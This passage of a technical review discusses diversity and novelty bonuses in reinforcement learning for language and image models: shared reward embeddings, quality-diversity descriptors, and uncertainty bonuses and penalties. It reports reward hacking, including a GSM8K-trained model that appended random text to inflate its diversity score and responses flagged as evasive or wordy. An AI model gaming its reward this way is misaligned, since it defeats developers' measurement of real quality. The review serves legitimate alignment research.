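For image generators, some evidence comes from reward scores. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 give very similar scores to different images made from the same prompt. They show example images but don't give a number for a whole dataset.

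Small differences in score can still have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a hypothetical example from the paper, scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39. If the gaps in the first group are noise, the generator learns from them as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

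Sun and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish subtle differences between similar images. That may be true of the models' scores but not their embeddings, because images with nearly equal scores can still be far apart in directions that don't affect the score. Showing that the encoder had discarded the differences would require measuring the distances between the image embeddings.

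### Feature collapse in classifiers

Researchers had a similar problem earlier with image classifiers, when they tried to detect unfamiliar inputs using distances between embeddings. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier can learn to discard much of its input if the rest is enough to predict the training labels. Unfamiliar images may then get nearly the same embeddings as familiar ones. This is called feature collapse, and it makes the unfamiliar images impossible to detect from their embeddings.

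One remedy, distance-aware training, ties distances in the embedding to distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The lower bound prevents the encoder from merging different inputs, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the embedding.

Several methods encourage this with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. They use it with residual layers, which output x + f(x), the input plus a correction. If f shrinks every distance to at most c times its original size, with c below 1, any two outputs are at least (1 − c) times as far apart as their inputs. The layer therefore can't map two different inputs to the same point.

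Choosing the input distance is difficult. Shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes what it shows, whereas replacing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning. Postels and colleagues note that with an unsuitable distance, the encoder may still discard useful information or become too sensitive. Other methods make the encoder preserve information directly, for example by training a second network to reconstruct the input from the embedding. A reward model could use a similar extra objective, which would give it an incentive to preserve information that preference labels do not require. However, Postels and colleagues tested their methods on image classification and on labelling the parts of street scenes, and found that the resulting uncertainty estimates were often poorly calibrated when conditions changed.

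Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested an extra loss that makes a classifier's embeddings more compact by pulling those of each class towards a common centre. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, this improved classification accuracy but made unfamiliar images slightly harder to detect. The average AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

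The drop is small, and the experiment covers one kind of classifier on one small dataset, but it shows that an embedding can get better at its main task while its distances become less useful for another. The same could happen in a reward model, whose output is a single number. However, reward models usually start from large pretrained networks, so they may keep much more unused detail than a classifier trained from scratch.

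### The effect of layer and pooling

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so a diversity bonus can use vectors other than the one the scalar head reads. It can use an earlier layer or pool the vectors of several tokens, usually by averaging them.

Wang and colleagues compared some of these choices. Their full system takes vectors from six layers, spread from the tenth to the thirty-sixth. At each layer it combines the vector at the end of the response with the average over the response's tokens. The table shows how accurately the probes ranked responses using all or only some of these vectors.

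| Vectors used by the probes | Average ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| End token and token average, six layers | 67.04% |
| End token only, six layers | 66.50% |
| Token average only, six layers | 64.91% |
| End token and token average, last layer only | 66.53% |

For judging quality, the end token was more useful than the average, and the last layer alone did almost as well as all six. Compared with the other probes, the accuracy probe drew more on averaged vectors from layer 21, and the compliance probe drew more on the end token at layer 26.

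The best token position for scoring answers isn't necessarily the best for measuring how much they differ. In Puri and Prakash's Llama model, the embedding averaged over tokens was somewhat less focused on information relevant to ranking, but it preserved far more of the distance between answers after narrow fine-tuning.

The weaker ranking signal is an inference from Wang and colleagues' results, since Puri and Prakash didn't rank answers with averaged vectors. The advantage in distance also wasn't universal. In the Qwen models trained on harmful advice, both positions ended at angles of 11° to 13°. Neither paper tested which layer or pooling rule best separates equally good answers, so a developer would need to test this on their own reward model.

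## What goes wrong when one embedding does both jobs, and when is it harmless?

A shared embedding is harmless if it preserves the differences people want, the bonus doesn't reward differences nobody wants, and the generator can't increase the bonus by producing worse outputs. Preference training guarantees none of these conditions. Developers can often meet the second and third using only the embedding and the score. But if the encoder has discarded a difference, they need information from another source.

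### The two parts of a distance

For two outputs y and y′, let Δφ = φ(y) − φ(y′) be the gap between their embeddings and Δr = w·Δφ the gap between their scores. The part of Δφ that lies along w is

(Δr/‖w‖²)·w,

which has length |Δr|/‖w‖. Let Δφ⊥ be the rest of Δφ. It is perpendicular to w and doesn't affect the score, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖Δφ‖² = (Δr)²/‖w‖² + ‖Δφ⊥‖².

(For embeddings of length one, halving both sides gives the earlier formula for cosine distance.)

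A distance bonus can go wrong in three ways. If both terms are zero, the encoder has given the two outputs the same embedding, as in the examples from Dong and colleagues, and the bonus is zero. If only the first term is above zero, one output is a worse copy of the other, and the bonus rewards the drop in quality as if it were variety. If only the second term is above zero, the outputs score equally but differ in some other way. A diversity bonus is supposed to reward such differences, but the formula doesn't distinguish a new idea from a new layout.

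### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a short essay in favour of a carbon tax. The embedding has two coordinates, quality and format, and w = (1, 0), so the score equals the quality. The encoder doesn't record which argument an essay makes. A model writes four essays:

- A = (1, 0), a good essay in plain paragraphs
- B = (1, 0), an equally good essay in the same format, with a different argument
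- C = (1, 1), an equally good essay that presents A's argument as a bulleted list
- D = (0, 0), a badly written version of A

A method scores each pair of essays by its mean reward plus 0.6 times the distance between them. The table compares three ways to measure that distance. The last column uses an independent encoder that records only the argument, so the distance is 1 if the arguments differ and 0 otherwise.

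| Pair | Shared embedding | Shared embedding without the w direction | Argument encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two arguments) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| A and C (two formats) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| A and D (good and bad versions) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the shared embedding, A and B, the two essays with different arguments, get the lowest score of the three pairs. Reformatting A gets the full bonus. Even the pair with the bad copy scores higher than A and B, because its bonus of 0.6 is larger than the loss of 0.5 in mean reward.

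The bad copy's advantage depends on the weight of the bonus, β. Lowering one essay's score by g, with nothing else changed, reduces the pair's mean reward by g/2 and increases the distance by g/‖w‖, so the pair gains whenever β is greater than ‖w‖/2, whatever the size of g. Here the limit is 0.5, so a weight of 0.4 would rank the pair A and D below the pair A and B. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that additive bonuses are extremely sensitive to scale. Too small a weight may produce no variety, and too large a weight makes low-reward policies optimal. But lowering the weight doesn't solve the other two problems. For any positive β, adding C to A earns more than adding B.

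GRPO gives each output its own reward instead of scoring pairs. Suppose a group contains three copies of A and one other essay, and each essay's reward is its quality plus 0.6 times its mean distance from the other three. If the fourth essay is C, it gets 1.6 and each copy of A gets 1.2. The advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6, so the model learns to use bulleted lists. If the fourth essay is B, all four get 1.0 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the new argument. With the argument encoder, B would get 1.6 and each copy of A would get 1.2.

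If the fourth essay is D, it gets 0.6 and each copy of A gets 1.2, so the model still learns to avoid bad writing. D would score higher than the copies only if β were above 1.5. The worse copy is therefore less of a danger when each essay gets its own reward than when a method scores whole pairs.

An independent encoder doesn't remove the conflict with quality either. B and D make different arguments, so the argument encoder gives that pair 1.1, more than the 1.0 it gives A and C, even though D is badly written.

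### Corrections within the embedding

A developer can remove the w direction by subtracting each embedding's component along it:

φ⊥(y) = φ(y) − (w·φ(y)/‖w‖²)·w.

The distance between two corrected vectors is ‖Δφ⊥‖, so a difference in score alone no longer produces a bonus. In the example, this lowers the score for the pair A and D from 1.1 to 0.5 and leaves the other two pairs unchanged.

The correction takes little computation, but it removes only the one combination of features that the score uses. Wang and colleagues' probes showed that an embedding can hold several aspects of quality, so a damaged copy may also move in directions perpendicular to w and still receive a bonus for that movement.

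Another option is to limit the bonus according to quality, as *Forty Shades of Blue* does with a threshold. He et al. multiply an image's advantage by its diversity instead of adding a bonus, so only images that are both good and different benefit. Both methods depend on the quality score to identify a bad copy.

None of these corrections helps with A and B. Since φ(A) = φ(B), every function f gives f(φ(A)) = f(φ(B)). The function could be a new distance formula, a clustering rule, or a second neural network that takes φ as its only input and learns from human judgments of difference. Such a network could learn to ignore format, which would lower the score for A and C to 1.0, but it couldn't learn to reward the change of argument between A and B, because its input is identical for both essays. Recovering that difference requires going back to the text, either with another encoder or with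 an earlier layer of the reward model that still records the argument.

If an encoder keeps two outputs slightly apart, a correction can still enlarge the gap. A correction can also help when the embedding keeps a difference but straight-line distance misrepresents it. *Towards QD-suite* (Salehi and Doncieux, 2022) shows this with novelty search, an evolutionary method that favours solutions unlike those it already has. In the paper's test, every solution the search can reach lies on a spiral. Points on neighbouring turns are close together in a straight line but far apart along the curve.

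Without an archive of earlier solutions, the search was unlikely to cover the spiral unless it both measured distance along the curve and used mutations that didn't favour the outer turns. Anyone who knows the curve can calculate that distance from the points' positions alone, but in harder problems the right distance is usually unknown. Salehi and Doncieux also point out that current algorithms can't choose between two solutions with the same descriptor, even if one is much more fragile.

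### Payment for irrelevant variation

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it learned to exploit irrelevant variation. The quality reward checked only the final answer, so the model learned to solve the problem first and then add random text, which increased its measured diversity without lowering its quality reward.

The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between prompt and response, so that only relevant text would count. The model then added random text superficially related to the prompt. The problem didn't occur when the quality score came from a reward model, which scores the whole response and not just the final answer.

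A reward model can therefore discourage variation that people dislike, but not variation they don't care about, such as the bulleted list in essay C. This fault isn't specific to shared embeddings. A check of the final answer has no embedding to share, so the bonus in the mathematics experiment must have used a separate representation.

Developers can remove some irrelevant variation before it reaches the encoder. For models that write hidden reasoning before they answer, *Forty Shades of Blue* deletes the reasoning and embeds only the answer. This works for parts of the text that a developer can identify in advance, but not for differences in format or tone, which affect the whole answer.

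### Arguments for sharing

When two outputs have the same score, Δr is zero and the difference between their embeddings is perpendicular to w. A bonus restricted to equally scored outputs therefore can't reward an output for scoring lower, even without a correction. If the scores differ by at most ε, the component of the difference along w has length at most ε/‖w‖. This is a reason to select outputs of similar quality before comparing them. But A, B and C all have the same score, and a bonus computed in the shared embedding still rewards the new format and not the new argument.

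A stronger argument for sharing concerns differences in taste. Suppose that different people care about the same features but weight them differently, so that each person has their own weight vector u in place of w. If all these vectors have length one, the largest possible gap between two outputs' scores is

max |u·Δφ| = ‖Δφ‖,

which occurs when u points along Δφ. Embedding distance is then the largest score difference that any such person could assign to the two outputs. Outputs far apart are ones that somebody would score very differently, and nobody would distinguish two merged outputs. Under this assumption, merging does no harm.

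The assumption is that every taste is a weighted sum of the features in φ. In the worked example, no such sum can represent the taste of a reader who cares which argument an essay makes, because no choice of u separates A from B. Training with a single head on pooled preferences also does little to make the encoder keep features that would matter only under other weights.

### Different ways to do a task well

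In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) use the assumption of linear rewards to train simulated robots to do one task in several ways. A vector φ(s) describes the robot in each state s, and the rewards of interest are weighted sums of the vector's entries. A policy's successor features, ψ, are the long-run average of φ(s) over the states the policy visits. With weights w, the policy's average reward is w·ψ, which has the same form as a reward model's score.

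The method trains one policy at a time. The first policy maximises the task reward and reaches an average of v*. Each later policy maximises its difference from the earlier ones while keeping its average task reward at 0.9v* or more. One of the diversity rewards is

minimum of −φ(s)·ψₖ over all earlier policies k,

which pays the new policy for differing from whichever earlier one it most resembles. Another version compares it with the average of the earlier policies, but two policies with opposite successor features then cancel out.

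To apply the constraint, training combines the rewards as

σ·(task reward) + (1 − σ)·(diversity reward),

where σ lies between 0 and 1. The weight σ increases when the policy falls short of the required task reward and decreases when the policy exceeds it. Zahavy and colleagues often found that the diversity reward simply opposed the task reward, so a policy could be different only by doing worse. The bad essay D is the same kind of case. They argue that a fixed weighting might then swing between the two aims, while the constraint still produces good policies, though not diverse ones.

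The method found eight ways for a simulated two-legged walker to stand, including on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. All but one of the walker policies met the 90% requirement. A simulated dog learned several ways to stand on three legs when trained with a diversity reward, but always stood on four without it. The researchers judged variety only by looking at the movements and did not measure it numerically.

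They also prove that optimizing a set of policies for every possible choice of weights doesn't guarantee variety. When the set must do as well as possible under the worst choice of weights, the single policy with the shortest vector ψ can be enough, and adding others brings no benefit.

These results support measuring diversity in features tied to the reward, but the robot's features differ from a reward model's. They are joint positions and velocities supplied by the simulator, so preference training doesn't determine what information they keep. Even these features can lose information when averaged. A leg that swings evenly back and forth has the same average position and velocity as a leg held still in the middle. A learned embedding can lose information before averaging, and holding the score near its maximum doesn't restore it.

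### Descriptors aligned with quality

Quality-diversity algorithms are evolutionary methods that try to find the best possible solution of each of many kinds. They compare solutions by a descriptor, a short list of features of each solution's behaviour. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) showed that the performance of these algorithms depends on how closely the descriptor is aligned with quality.

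The follow-up paper *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines alignment as the degree to which finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. A closely aligned descriptor has two properties:

- each descriptor value occurs with only a narrow range of quality
- the best quality attainable is similar at neighbouring values

Each of a reward model's embeddings has exactly one score, and the linear head gives nearby embeddings similar scores. Using the embedding for both jobs therefore looks ideal by the standard of alignment, but alignment only concerns how well a descriptor leads the search to good solutions, not whether it can tell them apart. The score itself, used as a one-number descriptor, would be perfectly aligned, but it would give all equally good outputs the same descriptor.

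*Quality Diversity* tested both uses with simulated robots in three mazes. One descriptor, the robot's final position, is closely aligned with quality because a robot that keeps reaching new positions eventually reaches the goal. But it can't distinguish between successful routes, because they all end at nearly the same point. The other descriptor, the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, does distinguish between routes, but a robot can produce every possible sequence of directions without ever reaching the goal.

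To measure quality and variety together, the researchers divided the direction descriptor into 1,024 bins and added up the best quality found in each. They scored every search this way, whichever descriptor had driven it. In the easiest maze, searches driven by final position scored poorly compared with the best searches that used direction.

In the hardest maze the order reversed, and searches driven by final position did better even on variety of direction, because they led to good solutions. Only one method driven by direction alone found the goal, and it produced just two solutions in 20 runs. A method that used both descriptors was among the best in all three mazes.

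Aligned descriptors help when good solutions are hard to find, but people still need a second descriptor to get the variety they want. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) calls the usual descriptor orthogonal to quality, and *Quality Diversity* explains that the diversity people find interesting usually isn't aligned with quality. For example, an engineer may want robot designs with different numbers of legs, even though more legs don't by themselves make a robot walk better.

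Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, distinguish between driving descriptors, which help find solutions, and describing descriptors, which tell solutions apart. They credit Pugh and colleagues with the idea of alignment and define it formally as the requirement that the probability of finding a successful solution approach one as the number of trials grows. In one of their examples, a robot must reach a particular point, but the descriptor records only its final orientation, so the robot can produce endless variety by turning on the spot.

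Their own experiments show that a descriptor can be useful without being aligned. They compared 15 methods in 10 simulated grasping set-ups and described each attempt by where the gripper first touched the object. This descriptor is misaligned because trying every contact point doesn't guarantee a successful grasp. Even so, methods that prioritised successful attempts when generating new ones produced large sets of diverse grasps and far outperformed the rest. Selecting for quality thus made up for much of the lack of alignment.

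Finding acceptable answers is often the easier part of the problem for a pretrained language model, so its situation is more like the easiest maze than the hardest. The quality reward also already directs training towards good outputs. There is therefore probably less reason to use an aligned difference measure for such a model than for a robot that rarely reaches its goal. There could be more reason to use one on problems that the model almost never solves.

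### Features learned for a purpose

Learned descriptors can work better than hand-made ones. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016) learned descriptors for families of maze tasks. Searches using them outperformed searches using hand-coded or generic descriptors, and also outperformed a search that pursued the objective directly. These descriptors had to help a search succeed, though, and the experiments don't show whether they would separate solutions that succeed equally well.

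*Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution* (Bossens and Tarapore, 2021) trains a descriptor to make the whole collection useful. A small neural network turns a broad list of measured behaviours into a few descriptor features. The method runs several quality-diversity algorithms with different versions of this network, rates each collection on a user-chosen goal, and keeps adjusting the network to produce better collections. In tests on function optimisation and a six-legged robot, the collections performed better on average after unexpected changes than those from two automatic alternatives, including AURORA, which learns its descriptor without a user-chosen goal.

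A reward model has a different objective, since it is trained to score single outputs and its training doesn't measure whether a collection is useful. Bossens and Tarapore also keep the original list of behaviours in a database, so a later version of the descriptor can recover a feature that an earlier one dropped. A correction applied only to φ(y) has no such record. Their results therefore support learning features for diversity, but they don't show that features learned for scoring will also work for diversity.

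### D²-Align as a correction to the reward

D²-Align corrects the score within HPS-v2.1's embedding space. Ignoring the steps that scale vectors to length one, its formula for the corrected text vector simplifies to

t̃ = t − b + 1.5·2b = t + 2b.

The corrected reward is then approximately

t̃·φ(y) = t·φ(y) + 2b·φ(y).

D²-Align adds the same preference direction, b, to the reward for every prompt. It doesn't compare the images with one another, so a generator that always produces the image with the highest corrected score still gets the maximum reward.

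Chen, Hu and colleagues interpret b as a correction for the reward model's bias, but the loss that trains b only raises the corrected score of images from the untrained generator. It uses no human judgments and no measure of diversity. Under the approximation above, this loss pushes b towards the average embedding of those images. The correction may therefore work partly by rewarding images that resemble the generator's original output, which would limit how far training can move the generator.

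They built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure the loss of variety. It has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for faces, artistic styles, object layouts and photographic tones. Each category has its own measure:

- **Faces:** the average cosine similarity between face embeddings from the recognition model ArcFace. Lower values mean more varied faces.
- **Styles:** an estimate of how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images can match as nearest neighbours in a style encoder, relative to the result for other real paintings.
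- **Layouts:** one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in images of the same prompt.
- **Tones:** the combined spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The layout measure comes closest to measuring what a diversity bonus is meant to increase, because it compares several images generated from one prompt. None of the four measures uses HPS-v2.1's image embedding, so they can detect variety that the reward model's encoder misses.

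The table shows results for the image generator FLUX before and after training on HPS-v2.1. DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for image generators, and SRPO is a different reward-training method.

| Generator | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety | HPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
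| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| DanceGRPO with b | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

D²-Align improved on the untrained generator in all four kinds of variety while raising the HPS score. In one study, 20 people compared images from five generators for 100 prompts and chose D²-Align's as the best overall in 48.2% of cases. In another, 20 people judged 80 sets of images for variety and chose D²-Align most often in every category. For tone, they chose it 33.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for untrained FLUX and 7.7% for Flow-GRPO.

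Part of the difference from the GRPO methods may come from the amount of training. D²-Align and SRPO trained the generator for 20 steps, while Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO trained it for 300. SRPO also kept much more variety than the GRPO methods, without using b.

The fairest test of the correction is DanceGRPO with and without b, because only the reward changed. Adding b improved all four measures of variety, so correcting the reward can help. But it left the HPS score at 0.319, close to the untrained generator's 0.310 and well below the 0.361 reached without b. Variety may have improved because the correction removed a harmful bias, or because it kept the generator closer to its starting point. Comparing this result with a DanceGRPO run without b, stopped at the same HPS score, would help separate these explanations.

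The correction can't recover features that the image encoder discards, and neither explanation requires it to. Variety in those features has to survive from the untrained generator or arise by accident. The results don't include distances between images in HPS-v2.1's own embedding, so they don't show how much of the measured variety is in those features.

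## Does rewarding novelty in this space send outputs where the reward model is unreliable?

Rewarding novelty can send outputs where the reward model is unreliable, although not every novelty bonus does. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores are less reliable for outputs unlike those in its training data. The leverage score, which some methods use as a novelty bonus, has the same formula as the uncertainty of a linear reward. Some researchers add it to the reward and others subtract it. Whether adding it is dangerous depends on which outputs the formula compares new ones against, and on whether anyone labels the new outputs.

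### One formula with two signs

Suppose people rate outputs with numbers, and a developer fits the scalar head w to the ratings by Bayesian linear regression while φ stays fixed. The ratings have noise of variance s², and before any data arrive each weight has variance s²/λ. The predicted score w·φ of a new output then has variance

s² · φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ,

where Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over the rated outputs. Apart from the factor s², this is the leverage score.

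Real reward models learn from comparisons, which changes Σ. A comparison depends only on the gap Δφ between two embeddings, so each training pair adds approximately p(1 − p)·ΔφΔφᵀ to Σ, where p is the predicted probability that people prefer one output to the other. Suppose every training pair contains either two plain essays or two bulleted lists, never one of each. If Σ is computed from single outputs, both formats look familiar. If it is computed from gaps, the effect of format on the score remains uncertain, as it should, because no pair compared the two formats.

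Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both uses of the uncertainty from one expression. If the reward of an output has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score to use in training is

μ + σ²/2β or μ − σ²/2β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The plus sign comes from averaging over all plausible rewards, and the minus sign from guarding against an unfavourable one. With μ = 1, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the output is worth 1.2 to an optimist and 0.8 to a pessimist. Substituting the variance above for σ² gives a leverage bonus of weight s²/2β, or a penalty of the same size. All of this is derivation, and the paper reports no experiments.

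### Novel compared with what?

The formula measures uncertainty about the reward only if Σ comes from the data that trained the reward model. In a simplified example, the embedding records only format, with (1, 0) for a plain essay and (0, 1) for a bulleted list. Setting λ and s to 1 and building Σ from single outputs gives these leverage scores:

| Outputs in Σ | Plain essay | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
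| Current group: 1 plain, 3 bulleted | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Past outputs: 99 plain, 99 bulleted | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward model's training data: 999 plain, 9 bulleted | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A bonus based on the current group favours the plain essay, the format most like the reward model's training data. A bonus based on that training data favours the bulleted list a hundred times as strongly as the plain essay, and so pushes the generator towards outputs whose scores are less reliable. The two bonuses can also favour the same output when most of the group resembles the training data, because the output that differs most from the group will then often be the one least like the training data.

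Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty against the current group during training, and against the outputs already chosen when they select a varied subset from a larger pool. Their quality reward checks whether the answer is correct, so novelty can't lead the model to answers that a learned scorer overrates. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, their trained model did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model with 256. This is good evidence for rewarding leverage when the score is dependable, but it doesn't test the bonus with a learned reward.

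### Penalties for uncertain scores

The clearest early test of last-layer uncertainty in a reward model comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They build a matrix M from the embeddings of all the preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data, and define the uncertainty of a response as

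U = b·√(φᵀM⁻¹φ),

where b sets the width of the confidence interval. They prove that, with high probability, the error of the predicted reward is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models the useful evidence is experimental.

To measure the error directly, they used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. It labelled the data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which then supplied the reward for PPO training. As training continued, the smaller model's scores rose above the larger model's, and U generally rose with the gap. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. U therefore indicated where the scores became unreliable, at least when another network defined the true reward.

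Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared several ways of using the uncertainty. One subtracts a penalty from each response's score. Another, AdvPO, finds the plausible weights w least favourable to the policy's average response, relative to a set of reference responses. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the results. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, omitting ties.

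| Method | Compared with | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per response | PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Penalty per response | Penalty from three 3B reward models | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |
| AdvPO | PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO | Penalty per response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |

Subtracting the uncertainty helped in both tasks. AdvPO's large lead on summaries shrank when PPO also used the reference responses, so part of that lead came from those responses.

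AdvPO also leaves more room for variety than a penalty on each response. Its penalty is b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the gap between the policy's average embedding and the references' average. Suppose half the responses differ from the references in one unfamiliar direction and the other half differ equally in the opposite direction. Then g is zero, and so is the penalty, even though each response is unfamiliar. If w is wrong along that direction, it overrates one half and underrates the other by the same amount, so the average score is still right. A penalty appears once the policy starts to favour the overrated half. This follows from the formula, and the experiments didn't measure diversity.

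*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies a similar penalty in the compressed embedding of its own reward model. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance

√((φ − m)ᵀC⁻¹(φ − m)),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. It thus measures distance from the generator's starting point, not from the reward model's training data. The researchers had GPT-4 flag responses that were evasive, off-target, wordy or repetitive as reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses were consistently outliers in the compressed embedding. With Llama2-7B, adding the penalty produced 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses on prompts about harmful requests, but only 28.2% to 24.2% on prompts that asked for help.

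A leverage bonus in that embedding, with the starting model's responses as its reference set, would be largest for the responses that GPT-4 flagged. A bonus based on Euclidean or cosine distance would favour hacked responses much less, because Euclidean distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses. In an ordinary reward model's embedding, outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking. This result rests on a visual comparison of plots, but it is a reason not to treat every unusual output as an error.

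Leverage also captures only the uncertainty that comes from too little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines this uncertainty with the kind that comes from noisy and inconsistent human labels, and reduces the reward when either is high. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in a simple grid world, which is far removed from open-ended text. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters for diversity because readers who split evenly between a sonnet and a free-verse poem will still disagree after thousands of comparisons, even though the leverage of both poems would by then be close to zero.

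### Bonuses that bring in new labels

The argument for adding uncertainty to the reward assumes that the generator's new outputs return to people for labelling. An unfamiliar output may be better than anything seen so far, and a label will settle the question. If an output has leverage u and people then rate n outputs with the same embedding, its leverage falls to

u/(1 + nu).

Nine ratings reduce the bonus from 1 to 0.1. It disappears as the scorer learns, and if the output was overrated, the ratings also correct its score. For reinforcement learning in general, *EUBRL* (2025) uses uncertainty to direct exploration but also limits the influence of reward estimates where they are uncertain.

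Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive such a bonus for language models in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. They compute Σ from the differences between the paired responses' embeddings, using all the preference pairs collected so far. For a fixed φ and a reward linear in φ, they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If φ gives every response its own dimension, the bonus becomes 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the response has appeared.

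Exact repeats are rare in text, so the practical method, COPO, estimates the count N with a small network. Each time a response appears, COPO gives it a new random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict the list from a frozen language model's last hidden state. The network can learn the list exactly if the response appears only once. If it appears m times, the best prediction is the average of the m lists, whose mean squared entry is about 1/m, so the size of the prediction gives an estimate of the count. But the counts cover the generator's recent responses, so the practical bonus measures novelty relative to past outputs and no longer uses the theory's matrix of labelled pairs.

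After three rounds of training, COPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, was 26.9% with the Zephyr model, compared with 22.2% for the same kind of training without the bonus. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 35.5% and 33.2%. Changing the bonus's weight lowered Llama's win rate, to 33.8% at a tenth of the chosen weight and 34.8% at five times that weight. In Zephyr's last round, responses became about 5% longer and the adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged length, since a longer response can be novel compared with earlier ones.

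Their labels came from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model that stayed fixed throughout. New labels could therefore correct what the policy had learned about its new responses only as far as PairRM ranked those responses correctly. The gains show that exploration can help with a fixed labeller, but the experiments did not test the case that the theory describes, in which the labels come from the true preferences.

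Some bonuses described as optimistic don't favour uncertain outputs. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study methods that train the reward model both to fit the preference data and to maximise the best attainable penalised reward. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, this leads to the same policies as training without the bonus, because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary and training can increase the bonus by raising every score for a prompt equally. With several other penalties, the bonus favours responses the reference model already produces often. Their replacement raises rewards for responses that are rare under the reference model, and it outperformed several of the earlier methods. However, rarity under the reference model is not the same as distance from the reward model's training data.

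Fresh labels can also carry very little information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that earlier guarantees for online methods require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 0.25 when the responses are equally good but 0.0066 when their scores differ by five points, so the lopsided comparison provides about a 38th as much information. If a developer always compares new responses with those of a weak starting model, the new responses nearly always win, and the labels don't show which new response is best. Chen and colleagues' method therefore periodically replaces the comparison model with a better one, which removes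 the exponential growth.

### When the reward model stays frozen

If the reward model never changes, a bonus based on its training data doesn't fall, however often the generator produces the same overrated output. A bonus based on past outputs falls as that output becomes common, but the reward model still overrates it as much as before.

Selecting for high scores makes the reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs more harmful. Suppose the true quality of outputs has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, an output scoring 2 has an expected quality of 1.6. If the error's standard deviation is 2, that expected quality is only 0.4. A novelty bonus that favours unfamiliar outputs increases the share of candidates with large errors, and selecting for high scores then favours those whose errors are positive.

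*Rubric Curriculum RL* shows how a fixed scorer can fail even without a novelty bonus. When a frozen judge graded stories against a fixed list of criteria, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model didn't improve consistently. In a comparison averaged over five runs, the win rate levelled off at about 55% to 65% with fixed criteria. It reached about 75% after 1,300 steps with the paper's method, which adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

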